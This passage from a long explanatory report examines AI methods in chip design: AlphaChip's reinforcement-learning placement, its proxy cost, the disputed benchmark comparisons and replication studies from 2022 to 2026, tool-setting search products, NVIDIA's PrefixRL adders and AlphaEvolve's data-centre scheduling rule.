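A is the amount by which the result beat the estimate, and r is the new probability of a move divided by its old probability. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a layout beat the estimate, making one of its moves up to 20% more likely raises the score, but any further increase in probability does not. This prevents a few lucky layouts from changing the network too much.

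### Practising on older blocks

AlphaChip can reuse what it learned on earlier blocks, whereas annealing and RePlAce start from scratch on each one. To find a suitable design for the graph network, the team trained it to predict the wirelength and congestion of 10,000 layouts, 2,000 from each of five TPU blocks. For the main comparison, they pre-trained the complete system on 20 blocks for 48 hours and fine-tuned it on each new block for up to six hours.

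A pre-trained network can place a new block in under a second, though fine-tuning improves the result. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a reply to critics of the method, reports that on Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 macros, a network trained from scratch took 48 hours to approach the quality the pre-trained one reached in six. Pre-training on 20 blocks also gave better layouts than pre-training on two or five. With only two, the network soon overfitted to them, and its layouts for a new block got worse.

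### Calculating the proxy cost

AlphaChip minimises an estimate of the layout's quality that is quick to compute. To estimate wirelength, it draws a box around the ends of each connection and adds the box's width to its height:

**length = (max x − min x + 1) + (max y − min y + 1)**

If a wire joins components in squares (2, 3), (5, 3) and (4, 7), the smallest box containing them is 4 squares wide and 5 high, so the wire's estimated length is 9. The software adds up these estimates for all the connections, with a correction for those that join many components. To estimate congestion, it assigns each wire a simple route and averages the congestion of the most crowded 10% of squares. Density measures how tightly the components are packed.

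The three estimates form a weighted sum. In later public tests, which dispute Google's results, Cheng and colleagues used:

**proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion**

One of their test circuits was BlackParrot, an open-source processor design. AlphaChip's layout for it had a wirelength score of 0.066, a density of 0.755 and a congestion of 1.053, so its cost was:

**0.066 + 0.5 × 0.755 + 0.5 × 1.053 = 0.970**

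The wirelength estimate makes up only 7% of BlackParrot's total cost. Making the wires 10% longer would add 0.0066, which a 1.3% drop in congestion would cancel out. The choice of weights therefore strongly affects which layouts AlphaChip prefers. The 2020 version scored only wirelength and congestion and used density as a limit. The 2021 version also scored density, but gave density and congestion weights of 0.01 each. With those weights, wirelength would make up nearly four-fifths of BlackParrot's cost if the three scores were on the same scale.

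Mirhoseini and colleagues tried several congestion weights on one block. Higher weights reduced congestion up to a point but lengthened the wires, and 0.1 gave the best balance. The proxy cost does not measure timing or power, so the team relied on shorter wires generally being faster and using less power, and then checked the finished layouts with commercial software.

### Google's comparison on five blocks

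The 2021 paper compared AlphaChip with RePlAce and with the layouts Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU. None of the five test blocks was among the 20 used for training. The table shows two of the measures, and lower is better for both. The delay is how late the slowest signal arrived, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

| Block | Delay, AlphaChip | Delay, engineers | Delay, RePlAce | Wire, AlphaChip | Wire, engineers | Wire, RePlAce |
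|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 ps | 136 ps | 374 ps | 51.3 m | 51.1 m | 52.1 m |
| 2 | 59 ps | 75 ps | 97 ps | 59.1 m | 62.9 m | 61.1 m |
| 3 | 11 ps | 18 ps | 193 ps | 20.8 m | 20.7 m | 18.8 m |
| 4 | 52 ps | 58 ps | 58 ps | 28.5 m | 29.2 m | 27.4 m |
| 5 | 68 ps | 107 ps | 156 ps | 36.6 m | 38.0 m | 31.8 m |

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that were "superior or comparable" to the engineers' in all key metrics. Their worst delay was smaller than that of the engineers' layouts on every block. They also used less area on four blocks, and less power and shorter wires on three. Where they did worse on area, power or wire length, the gap was less than 2%.

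The description "comparable" is harder to defend for the total lateness of all signals, which was worse in the reinforcement-learning layouts than in the engineers' layouts on three blocks. On block 2 it was 170 nanoseconds, against 98 for the engineers. Horizontal congestion was also higher on four blocks, though always below the 1% that the team considered the limit for a usable layout.

RePlAce produced the shortest wires on three blocks, up to 13% shorter than AlphaChip's, but it never had the lowest worst-case delay. A layout with short wires overall can still have one path that is too long. The team judged RePlAce's layouts for blocks 1, 2 and 3 unusable because of late signals or congestion. They had run it mostly on default settings and without its timing optimisation option, so a specialist might have got better results.

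Google ran the tests on only five blocks, all of them its own and confidential. The figures also come from a stage before detailed routing, when the software has planned only the wires' approximate paths. The engineers' results may come from a slightly different version of the software.

A separate comparison measured AlphaChip against simulated annealing on estimated wirelength and congestion. The team ran annealing with 80 combinations of settings and random starting points and kept the best result. On average, its wirelength was 14% higher than AlphaChip's and its congestion 24% higher. If one graphics processor counts as ten ordinary ones, annealing used 2,880 processor-hours per block and AlphaChip used 1,920, excluding pre-training. Pre-training took about 19,200 processor-hours on the same count. Spread over 25 new blocks, it would add 768 hours to each, and AlphaChip would still use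 slightly less processor time than annealing, but for a single block it would use far more.

Google also ran an unpublished test on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020, which Goldie and colleagues described four years later. The engineer responsible for each block ranked layouts from AlphaChip, human experts and two commercial placers without knowing which was which, and a panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4, with three ties, and the other 15 to 1, with four ties. It also came first more often than the human experts did. Blind ranking on final quality is a better test than comparing proxy costs. However, Google says the licences for the commercial software prohibit public comparisons, so outsiders cannot check the results or learn which placers it used.

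### Use at Google and MediaTek

Good test results did not persuade Google's chip designers straight away. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to earn the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the metrics. They give these dates for when Google sent the designs to be manufactured, a step engineers call tape-out, or for when it adopted them:

| Chip | AlphaChip layouts | Date |
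|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 10 | August 2020 |
| TPU v5p | 15 | September 2021 |
| Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU | 25 | October 2022 |
| Axion, a general-purpose processor | 7 | March 2024 |

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, published in September 2024, called AlphaChip's layouts "superhuman" and reported that the system had designed more of each successive TPU. AlphaChip's wires were 3.2% shorter than those in the TPU engineers' placements on v5e and 6.2% shorter on Trillium, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*.

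The growing number of layouts is good evidence that the TPU team found AlphaChip useful, because a poor layout would harm a very expensive product. The wirelength figures are harder to interpret because they may cover only the blocks where the team chose AlphaChip's layout, leaving out those where the engineers did better. Google DeepMind also did not say how much the shorter wires improved the chips' speed or power use, or how many blocks people placed.

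The team also used older methods in production. For a TPU design described in the 2021 paper, it ran simulated annealing on AlphaChip's finished layouts. This shortened the wires by about another 1%, partly by flipping macros, which AlphaChip could not do. A simpler program that only adjusted the macros' orientation later replaced the annealing step and took a few minutes.

MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, adapted AlphaChip for its most advanced chips. The Decoder reports that these include a Dimensity chip for Samsung phones. Google DeepMind says the adapted version sped up development and improved power, performance and area, but gives no figures. MediaTek says it combined the technique with "the industry's best practices", so it is unclear how much AlphaChip contributed.

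### Checks before fabrication

AlphaChip proposes a layout that the design team can discard, whereas a command from Google's cooling software changes a real pump or valve within minutes. In the TPU project described in 2021, Google automated the work up to the placement of the standard cells, then sent the design to another company for detailed routing and further optimisation. According to *Placement in Advanced Technology Nodes* (Yu, 2021), engineers in a typical project build the clock network after placement, route the other wires and correct the timing. The design must then pass final checks before fabrication.

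| Stage | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Routing | Too many wires for the available space |
| Timing analysis | Signals that arrive too late |
| Design-rule check | Shapes or gaps that the factory cannot make reliably |
| Layout-versus-schematic check | Missing or incorrect connections |
| Testing after fabrication | Faults in the finished chips |

These checks do not use AlphaChip's proxy cost. If the network found a layout that scored well only because the congestion estimate was wrong, the routing software would still run out of space. The monitor in a cooling plant is less independent because it often reads the same sensors as the software it is checking.

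On one circuit that Cheng and colleagues tested, a design-rule check found wires too close together near some macros, whichever method had placed the macros. The researchers traced the fault to a few connection points that their design files had covered by mistake. Engineers who find such a fault before tape-out can correct it and run the check again.

AlphaChip also has very little control over what the chip does. It can move macros but cannot add or remove them or change the logic. Sha's fast sorting program similarly could rearrange the items in a list but not alter them. Engineers test the logic separately, mostly in simulation, and the layout-versus-schematic check confirms that the layout still contains the same circuit.

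A layout fault that gets through every check is more serious than a wrong water temperature in a cooling system, which operators can correct in minutes. A macro can't be moved once the chip is made, so replacing the chip would mean paying for another production run and waiting for it.

The checks also do not require the layout to be the best available. If a layout meets every limit but uses 3% more power than necessary, every chip made from it will waste that power. Engineers can detect the waste only by placing the same block with another method and comparing the two layouts after routing.

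## The dispute over the chip floorplanning results, 2022 to 2026

Google published its AlphaChip results without the confidential TPU blocks it had tested, so nobody outside the company could repeat the comparison. The dispute over the results began inside Google and covers three separate questions: whether the method works, whether it beats older methods, and whether the 2021 paper in *Nature* contained enough evidence for its claims.

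### An internal study and a dismissal

In the *Nature* paper, AlphaChip had beaten simulated annealing. Another group at Google, including the engineer Satrajit Chatterjee, thought the paper had used a weak version of annealing. Their manuscript, "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement", described a better version that had two extra kinds of move and began from a sensible layout, for example with the macros in a spiral around the edge of the canvas.

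They tested it on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM and concluded annealing did better than AlphaChip. The chip-design researcher Igor Markov wrote in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that on one IBM circuit, AlphaChip's estimated wiring was 60% longer than that of the academic placer RePlAce.

Google refused to let the group publish. Goldie and colleagues report that a company committee reviewed the manuscript and found its conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments". They also say another Google team had reproduced AlphaChip's results on the original data, and that they gave the committee scripts with which AlphaChip beat the stronger annealing. They do not give the scores, so outsiders cannot check this. Chatterjee disputes the committee's independence, alleging that its chairs reported to Jeff Dean, a senior author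 of the *Nature* paper.

Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022, and he sued. Chatterjee (2023), in *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial*, claimed wrongful termination and a breach of section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking or refuse to take part in it. He alleged that the research involved fraud and that Google was withholding unfavourable results while it pursued a large cloud-computing deal. Goldie and colleagues responded by citing a sworn statement from a Google investigator, who recalled Chatterjee saying he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it.

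In July 2023 the court refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a legal claim if they were true. No later ruling appears in accounts of the dispute from 2026. A verdict would not settle how good AlphaChip is, because the case depends on what Chatterjee reasonably believed and why Google fired him.

### The San Diego replication

Google released code for the method in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to use it to reproduce the results. They objected in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* that the release had no dataset and too little code to do so. Google supplied two important parts, the proxy cost calculation and the program that positions clusters of cells, only in compiled form, so the team worked out how these parts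 behaved and rewrote them.

In their 2023 comparison, annealing and a commercial tool from Cadence both did better than AlphaChip. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University combined their figures with his own records of academic placers, which go back more than 20 years. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports that, in his average over 18 circuits, annealing needed 17% more wire than RePlAce, and AlphaChip needed 35% more.

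Goldie and colleagues replied in November 2024 that the San Diego team had not run their method properly. The team had skipped pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compared to judging the Go program AlphaGo before it had trained on any games. The team had also used 26 programs to collect experience instead of Google's 512, and eight graphics processors instead of 16. On the four circuits with public training records, the network either was still improving when training stopped or had become unstable.

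The omission of pre-training was the most serious of these objections, because AlphaChip's main claimed advantage is that it learns from earlier chips. The San Diego team had some excuse for omitting it, since Google had said in its guide to the code in 2022 that training from scratch gave results comparable to the paper's or better, and the release had no scripts for pre-training. Goldie and colleagues say the code always supported pre-training, since it only means running the program on several circuits.

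They also objected to the test circuits, which used manufacturing processes of 45 and 12 nanometres (nm), while the TPU blocks used processes below 7 nm. Smaller numbers denote newer processes with smaller features. Below about 10 nm, factories often have to print one layer in several passes, and space for wires runs out at lower densities. Markov's article partly answers this objection. If every coordinate shrinks by the same factor, estimated wirelength does too, so a placer that produces shorter wires at 45 nm should also do so at 7 nm. The argument covers estimated wirelength but not congestion, which depends on the factory's rules.

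Both sides complained about secrecy. Goldie and colleagues said they had asked the San Diego team more than ten times for the processed circuit files behind its 45 nm results and had not received them.

### *Nature* investigates

Andrew Kahng, one of the San Diego team's leaders, had written the commentary that introduced the paper in *Nature* in 2021. On 20 September 2023 the journal's editors warned readers that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims and that an investigation was under way. Kahng retracted his commentary the next day because new information about the methods had changed his assessment.

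The investigation ended in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote a message in which one of *Nature*'s chief editors wrote that there was "little that actually needs correcting". That September, the journal removed its warning and published an addendum by the paper's authors. At about the same time, Google released a checkpoint, a copy of a network already trained on 20 TPU blocks.

Part of the addendum dealt with a step the original paper had not properly explained. Before AlphaChip ran, Google used a commercial program to give every component a rough position, which helped divide the cells into clusters of similar size. Critics suspected that AlphaChip was benefiting from a layout that other software had already partly worked out. The San Diego team had found in 2023 that these starting positions could shorten the final wires by up to 10%.

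Goldie and colleagues replied that AlphaChip never receives the positions. In their view, the San Diego test had spoiled the clusters by stacking all the components on one spot. They repeated the experiment on a TPU block without the step, and the wirelength hardly changed, from 5,176 to 5,133. A reader of *Communications of the ACM* objected that the components filled only 24% of this block, so any method was unlikely to produce a bad layout.

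Google was probably right on this point. Cheng and colleagues later repeated the test with newer code on a 7 nm version of the Ariane processor. They tried five starting conditions, one of which had no initial positions. The finished layouts had between 0.95 and 1.03 metres of wire, and the layout that started from the commercial program's positions had the most.

*Nature*'s decision is evidence that its editors found no error serious enough for a correction or retraction. It is little evidence of how AlphaChip compares with other placers on new circuits, which only more tests could show.

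### Markov's critique and the charge against it

In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined the published and leaked results into a general attack on the *Nature* paper. He noted that no reinforcement-learning method had reached the top five in an open placement contest that year. The article cited above is a revised version, which appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024.

Some of his points are technical. AlphaChip cannot move a macro once it has placed it, while annealing can swap any two macros at any stage. AlphaChip's coarse grid also tends to push small macros apart, which lengthens the wires between them. These limits make weak results plausible, but tests are needed to show how much they matter.

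Markov suspected that Google might have trained the released checkpoint on circuits later used to test it, since the company had not published its training data. Goldie and colleagues say he has no evidence for this. If Google had done so, the training should have helped AlphaChip in the later San Diego tests.

He was also unimpressed by Google's use of AlphaChip in its own chips, and suggested that the company might be accepting inferior layouts to support its research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, and their position is stronger because Google has far more at stake in its TPUs than in a paper.

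The fraud allegations are much more serious. Markov repeated them, citing Chatterjee's court filings, and wrote that they "still stand". Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. Neither *Nature*'s investigation nor any reported court ruling has found fraud.

Goldie and colleagues in turn accuse Markov of presenting "Stronger Baselines" as a separate evaluation although he had helped to write it, and of not disclosing that he held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing chip-design software. If so, the agreement between Markov and "Stronger Baselines" adds little independent support to the criticism, which then rests mainly on the San Diego study.

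In December 2024 the magazine's editor-in-chief, James Larus, invited Dean and his co-authors to submit their technical reply for peer review. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the magazine, later put an expression of concern, which is a warning rather than a finding, at the top of Markov's article. It announced an investigation into the article's content and "transparency of disclosure", which was still open in 2026.

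Others in the dispute have interests too. Kahng helped create RePlAce. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive, a company that applies AI to chip design, so AlphaChip's reputation now matters to their business. Readers need to take less of the San Diego work on trust, because the team has published its code and data, and at least two outside groups have reproduced its annealing results.

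### The second round of tests

Cheng and colleagues redid their study to address the objections. An IEEE journal accepted the new version in December 2025 after two rounds of review.

| Objection | Tests published in 2023 | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Trained from scratch | Also started from Google's checkpoint, and from networks the team pre-trained itself |
| Too little computing | 26 collecting programs, 8 graphics processors | 256 collecting programs, 8 graphics processors |
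| Training stopped too early | 200 rounds | Up to 400 rounds, with repeats for large circuits that failed |
| Old chip generations | 45 and 12 nm | 7 nm added |
| Rewritten scoring code | Team's own version in use | Google's program scores the final layouts |

The new tests still used half as many graphics processors and collecting programs as the *Nature* paper. Cheng and colleagues argue that this slowed training without making the layouts worse. The collecting programs only supply examples faster, and the network learned from the same number of examples at each step as in Google's work. Google's researchers had written in 2022 that using eight processors gave better results because it allowed that many examples per step.

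A comparison with Google's own published result supports the San Diego team. Google's best published proxy cost, where lower is better, was 0.787 for its own 7 nm version of Ariane. The team's AlphaChip runs reached 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 from Google's checkpoint, so the team was probably not running AlphaChip badly, at least on this circuit. Annealing reached 0.750 and needed 14% less wire than the AlphaChip run from the checkpoint.

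The team had also improved its annealing. The new version ran 80 searches at once and, at nine points during the run, replaced all but the best eight layouts with copies of those eight, to avoid spending time on poor ones. It cut the proxy cost by up to 26% compared with the team's earlier annealing, while using a quarter as many processors.

The main comparison used three open-source processor designs, Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool, each in 45, 12 and 7 nm versions. Cheng and colleagues used Cadence's software to fully route every layout before measuring the result. The *Nature* paper had stopped before detailed routing. Cadence's own macro placer produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine tests. Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven tests and a lower proxy cost in six. On the two larger designs, human experts' layouts beat AlphaChip's on the final measurements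 in five of six tests.

AlphaChip's best results were for total negative slack, the total lateness of all signals. Cheng and colleagues write that it was lower for AlphaChip than for annealing in six of the nine tests. Their table shows five for the version that started from Google's checkpoint, or six if the version trained from scratch is counted in the one test where it did better.

Some of that advantage may be luck. In the 7 nm Ariane test, AlphaChip's signals were late by 105 nanoseconds in total and annealing's by 141. But when the team repeated annealing from ten random starting points, 141 was the worst result and the average was 94. Human experts' layouts had less total lateness than the checkpoint version in all nine tests.

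Pre-training helped less than Google had reported. On Ariane, a network trained from scratch reached a good layout in about the same time as the pre-trained ones, whereas Google's researchers had found that starting from scratch took five times as long. On a circuit made from four copies of Ariane, with 532 macros, training from scratch failed, but training from the pre-trained checkpoint succeeded after 189 hours. Annealing took ten hours and produced a layout with 12% less wire.

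AlphaChip was also unreliable in these tests. One run could succeed and the next fail on the same machine, with the same circuit and random seed. One AlphaChip version never produced a layout for MemPool at 7 nm.

The new study leaves open how well AlphaChip performs in other setups. Google pre-trained its checkpoint on TPU blocks, so it may help more on another TPU block than on an unrelated processor. Goldie and colleagues had suggested adjusting the proxy cost for older manufacturing processes, but the San Diego team used the same weights throughout. The team also tested AlphaChip as *Nature* described it, with the original method for positioning cell clusters. Google now recommends a newer program, DREAMPlace, for that step, so current users may get better results.

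### A good score and a slow chip

The 45 nm version of BlackParrot shows what can go wrong when software minimises a proxy. The table lists the six layouts from lowest to highest proxy cost. In the computing times, one graphics processor counts as ten ordinary ones, as in the *Nature* paper.

| Layout | Proxy cost | Wire | Total lateness | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns | 896 |
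| AlphaChip, from checkpoint | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns | 21,507 |
| Cadence's placer | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 356 ns | 2.6 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 m | 1,203 ns | 19,068 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 868 ns | 0.3 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns | none given |

Of the six layouts, the human one has the worst proxy cost and the best timing, and the reverse is true of the annealing one. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs, the layout with the better proxy cost has more total lateness.

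Late signals limit how fast a chip can run. The test allowed each signal 1.3 ns, which corresponds to 769 MHz (million cycles a second). The slowest signal in AlphaChip's layout was 0.230 ns late, so without further repairs the block could run at about 654 MHz. The slowest signal in the human layout was 0.097 ns late, which allows about 716 MHz.

With density and congestion each at half weight, the human layout gains 0.012 over AlphaChip's for its shorter wires but loses 0.202 on density and 0.104 on congestion. These two penalties are meant to predict routing problems, but the routing software completed all six layouts without breaking the factory's rules, so the human layout's extra crowding caused no fault detected by the checks. AlphaChip's layout was less crowded but had 28% more wire.

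Different weights would fix only part of this. If density and congestion counted for 0.01 each, as in the *Nature* paper, and the scores were on the same scale, Cadence's layout would come first and the human layout would beat AlphaChip's. Annealing would still come second, although it has the worst timing. No choice of weights can fix that, because none of the three scores measures timing.

BlackParrot is an extreme case. On the 7 nm version of the same design, annealing beat AlphaChip on both proxy cost and total lateness. To see how often the proxy misleads, Cheng and colleagues compared 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7 nm Ariane, all with fairly good scores, using Kendall's rank correlation. It is +1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. If it is τ, and there are no ties, the layout with the better proxy cost is also better on the other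 measure in this share of pairs:

**share = (1 + τ) / 2**

| Final measure | τ | Share of pairs the proxy ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Wire length | 0.40 | 70% |
| Power | 0.32 | 66% |
| Total lateness | 0.09 | 55% |
| Delay of the slowest signal | 0.05 | 53% |

The proxy predicted timing barely better than chance. Cheng and colleagues concluded that minimising it is not a sound way to design a chip.

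Goldie and colleagues had already answered a similar finding from the 2023 study. They pointed out that the correlations were mostly positive, and that language models learn well from an equally noisy task, predicting the next word. They also objected that the San Diego team had left out layouts with high proxy costs. This objection is statistically fair, because leaving out bad layouts can hide a real relationship.

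But an optimiser works mostly among layouts that already score well, so its final choices depend on how well the proxy ranks layouts within that narrow range. The proxy may be useful for rejecting terrible layouts but nearly useless for picking the fastest of the good ones. Once the layouts are good, further training mostly improves the proxy score rather than the chip's speed.

The weakness of the proxy also affects the case against AlphaChip. Annealing's lower proxy cost in six of nine tests shows that it minimises Google's formula better, but this is weak evidence that it makes better chips. Its shorter wires are stronger evidence. The results from Cadence's placer and the human experts are stronger still, since neither was optimising for that formula.

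On BlackParrot, AlphaChip used about 8,000 times as much computing time as Cadence's placer, but the difference in money is small. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues give, AlphaChip's run would cost about $2,100 and annealing's about $36. A company designing a chip would gladly pay the extra $2,000 for a better layout, so the quality of the layouts matters much more than the cost of computing them.

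### What Google's own chips can show

Google's chips are good evidence that engineers can use AlphaChip's layouts in real products. Google's figures for an earlier chip, the TPU v4, also suggest that the method saved work. CHIPS Alliance's *How Google is Applying Machine Learning to Macro Placement* reports that AlphaChip needed 24 hours for a placement that took an engineer six to eight weeks. AlphaChip's placement had wires that were 3% shorter, but it had 23 more violations of the factory's design rules.

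It is harder to judge from these chips whether AlphaChip is better than other automatic methods. The TPU team could have had good reasons to choose it over manual placement even if Cadence's placer would have done better still. Google's 2020 blind test included two commercial placers, but outsiders cannot tell how carefully Google set them up or how they would compare with AlphaChip after several years of updates.

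Confidentiality explains why Google does not publish TPU designs, but not the lack of results on public circuits. As Madden told Communications of the ACM, every company has secrets, and public benchmarks let companies compare methods without revealing those secrets. The magazine later asked Google for benchmark results on AlphaChip but received none. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the magazine that people cannot say Google's claims are wrong, but that the research community has been unable to verify them.

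On the public evidence, Cadence's placer and human experts usually beat AlphaChip, and annealing at least matches it. AlphaChip could still be the best choice for TPU blocks, because Google can pre-train it on many earlier blocks of the same family. The San Diego team could not test this because those blocks are secret. Commercial tool makers do not seem convinced. Thomas Andersen, a vice president at Synopsys, said in 2026 that attempts to use reinforcement learning in core chip-design algorithms had not "really panned out", though his company competes with AlphaChip.

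The *Nature* paper gave too little evidence for its broader claims, whether or not its claims about TPU blocks were true. It compared AlphaChip with annealing only on estimated wirelength and congestion, so readers could not see which gave better timing. It used RePlAce on groups of cells, although Markov says analytical placers like it should work on individual cells. Goldie and colleagues reply that they consulted Kahng at length about the right settings. The paper also did not describe the engineers whose layouts it compared with AlphaChip's, or say how much effort they put in.

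Five blocks is also a small sample for such noisy measurements. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7 nm Ariane, the delay of the slowest signal had a standard deviation of about 30 picoseconds. In the *Nature* paper, AlphaChip's margins over the engineers were 52, 16, 7, 6 and 39 picoseconds, three of them well below 30. Results on the TPU blocks may be less noisy, though, and pure luck would produce five wins out of five only once in 32 tries. The results therefore make it plausible that AlphaChip could match Google's engineers on those blocks, but they do not show that it was the best method available in 2021.

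Google could settle most of the dispute without releasing any designs. Independent engineers could run AlphaChip, annealing and current commercial placers on the same TPU blocks under a confidentiality agreement, route every layout fully and repeat each run several times. They could then publish only relative scores, as Cheng and colleagues did for their 12 nm tests because they had to protect the manufacturer's data.

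## AI-chosen settings and AI-written code in chip design and job scheduling, 2020 to 2026

AlphaChip places a chip's macros itself. Engineers can also keep their existing programs and use AI to choose the programs' settings or rewrite small parts of their code.

### Searching over the settings of design tools

Commercial chip-design software has many settings, which control, for example, how much weight the software gives to saving power, how tightly it packs the cells and how much spare time it leaves for each signal. The best combination differs from one block of the chip to another. Engineers traditionally look for it by running the software, studying the result and changing a few settings.

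Synopsys, a large maker of chip-design software, launched DSO.ai in 2020 to automate trials of different settings. Its engineers got the idea from AlphaGo's 2016 victory, according to Synopsys' *How AI Revolutionized EDA Tools and Silicon Chip Design* (2023). Jim Gao got his idea for cooling from the same victory. Cadence released a rival product, Cerebrus, in 2021. Both companies say their products use reinforcement learning. The user lists the settings the program may change and the results that matter, such as power, timing and area. The program then runs the design software with several combinations of settings, learns from the results and picks the next combinations to try.

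The program cannot try every combination of settings. Ten settings with four options each give about a million combinations. If each run takes 12 hours and a company can do 30 at a time, trying them all would take 48 years. The program therefore needs a formula for choosing the next trial, which Diamantidis (2024), in *AI-Assisted Chip Design Tutorial*, calls an acquisition function. Such formulas usually favour combinations that look good or whose results are hard to predict. The exploratory rule in DeepMind's cooling patent is similar, but a bad trial in chip design wastes only computing time.

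The search can also leave the final trade-off to an engineer. Suppose one layout runs at 1.0 GHz on 90 milliwatts, a second at 1.1 GHz on 100, and a third at 1.05 GHz on 105. The third is slower than the second and uses more power, so the program can drop it. The other two lie on the Pareto front, where no layout is better than another on every measure, and the engineer picks one. AlphaChip's proxy cost, by contrast, fixes the weight of each measure in advance. The settings search can also score a layout using the design software's timing and power analysis, which the proxy cost leaves out.

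### What the customer evidence supports

Tom's Hardware reports that customers have used DSO.ai in more than 100 designs sent for manufacture. Synopsys announced in 2023 that the memory maker SK hynix had cut a design's cell area by 15% and its chip area by 5%. Samsung said in Cadence's launch announcement that Cerebrus had reduced power by more than 8% on some important blocks. Both results are customers' statements in sellers' announcements, and neither statement describes the baseline in detail. Independent tests are scarce, perhaps partly because software licences can forbid public comparisons, as Google said of the placers it had tested.

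A fair test would give the old method the same number of runs, because small changes in settings can shift the results of chip-design software almost at random. Suppose 30 combinations of settings are equally good, but the delay of the slowest signal varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 picoseconds. On average, the best of 30 runs will be about 20 picoseconds better than a typical run, and the best of five about 12. A program that made 30 runs would therefore seem to beat an engineer who made five, even if it had learned nothing. The customer still benefits, because the factory makes the best layout found. But a random search with the same number of runs might have done as well, so the number of finished chips does not measure how much the learning contributes.

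Thomas Andersen, one of the Synopsys engineers who started this work, said in 2026 that RL had not worked out in core design algorithms. In the same discussion, published by Semiconductor Engineering as *AI's Potential And Limitations In Chip Design*, he distinguished between using AI to run the tools and using it to replace them. He said AI is not necessarily better than other methods for placing millions of objects. Synopsys was concentrating on work that people do, such as debugging. This is consistent with selling DSO.ai, which automates an engineer's trials without changing the placement algorithm.

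### Smaller adders from reinforcement learning

RL has done better on some much smaller circuits. *PrefixRL* (2022), from NVIDIA, used it to design adders, the circuits that add two binary numbers.

The slow part of addition is the carry. Each position can create a carry, or pass on one that arrives from the position to its right. Two neighbouring groups of positions combine as follows:

**G = G₁ or (P₁ and G₂), P = P₁ and P₂**

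G means that a group creates a carry, and P means that it passes one on. Group 1 is on the left. The combined group creates a carry if the left group creates one, or if the right group creates one and the left group passes it on. A designer can combine the groups in many patterns and get the same answer. For 64-bit numbers, working from right to left needs only 63 combining cells, but a carry may have to go through all 63 in turn. One well-known tree design needs only six steps but uses 192 cells. Many useful designs fall between these two.

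PrefixRL represents an adder circuit as a grid and inserts or removes combining cells. It generates only legal circuits, so every candidate computes sums correctly. Conventional design software then turns each candidate into logic gates and measures its area and delay, which determine the reward. For the same delay, the best circuits took up to 16.0% less area than existing 32-bit designs and up to 30.2% less than existing 64-bit designs.

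NVIDIA says its Hopper chips contain nearly 13,000 instances of circuits designed by AI. One circuit it shows covers 31.4 square micrometres. If every instance were that size, together they would cover about 0.4 mm², or 0.05% of Hopper's 814 mm² H100 chip. The area saved would be tiny, although faster adders may matter more.

An adder suits RL because it is small enough for the software to measure every candidate design properly. NVIDIA has also applied RL to standard cells, another small-scale problem. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, the company has to redesign 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells for each new manufacturing process.

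### A language model that edits programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses large language models to improve computer programs. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores any version of the first (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

AlphaEvolve then takes an earlier version from a database and shows it to a language model, along with some other versions and their scores. The model proposes an edit, and the evaluator runs and scores the edited program. Promising versions go into the database, and the cycle repeats. In a later project to speed up encryption on Google's TPU chips, only high-scoring programs that gave correct results went back into the database, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

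The process resembles simulated annealing, except that a language model can draw on what it has learned about programming instead of making random changes. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so the search is less likely to get stuck. In tests on two mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they kept asking the model to improve the original program instead of building on earlier improvements.

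### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

Google's Borg software assigns each computing job to a machine. If a job uses up a machine's processors but leaves most of its memory free, no other job can use that memory. Google calls such unusable capacity stranded resources.

AlphaEvolve wrote a rule that ranks the machines with enough room for a job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The rule is:

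**score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)**

The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favours machines where the job takes equal shares of both. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. In this invented example, a job needs 8 processor cores and 16 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free before | c | m | Score | Free after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
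| A | 16 cores, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 | 8 cores, 16 GB |
| B | 10 cores, 64 GB | 0.80 | 0.25 | −4.56 | 2 cores, 48 GB |
| C | 32 cores, 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 | 24 cores, 48 GB |

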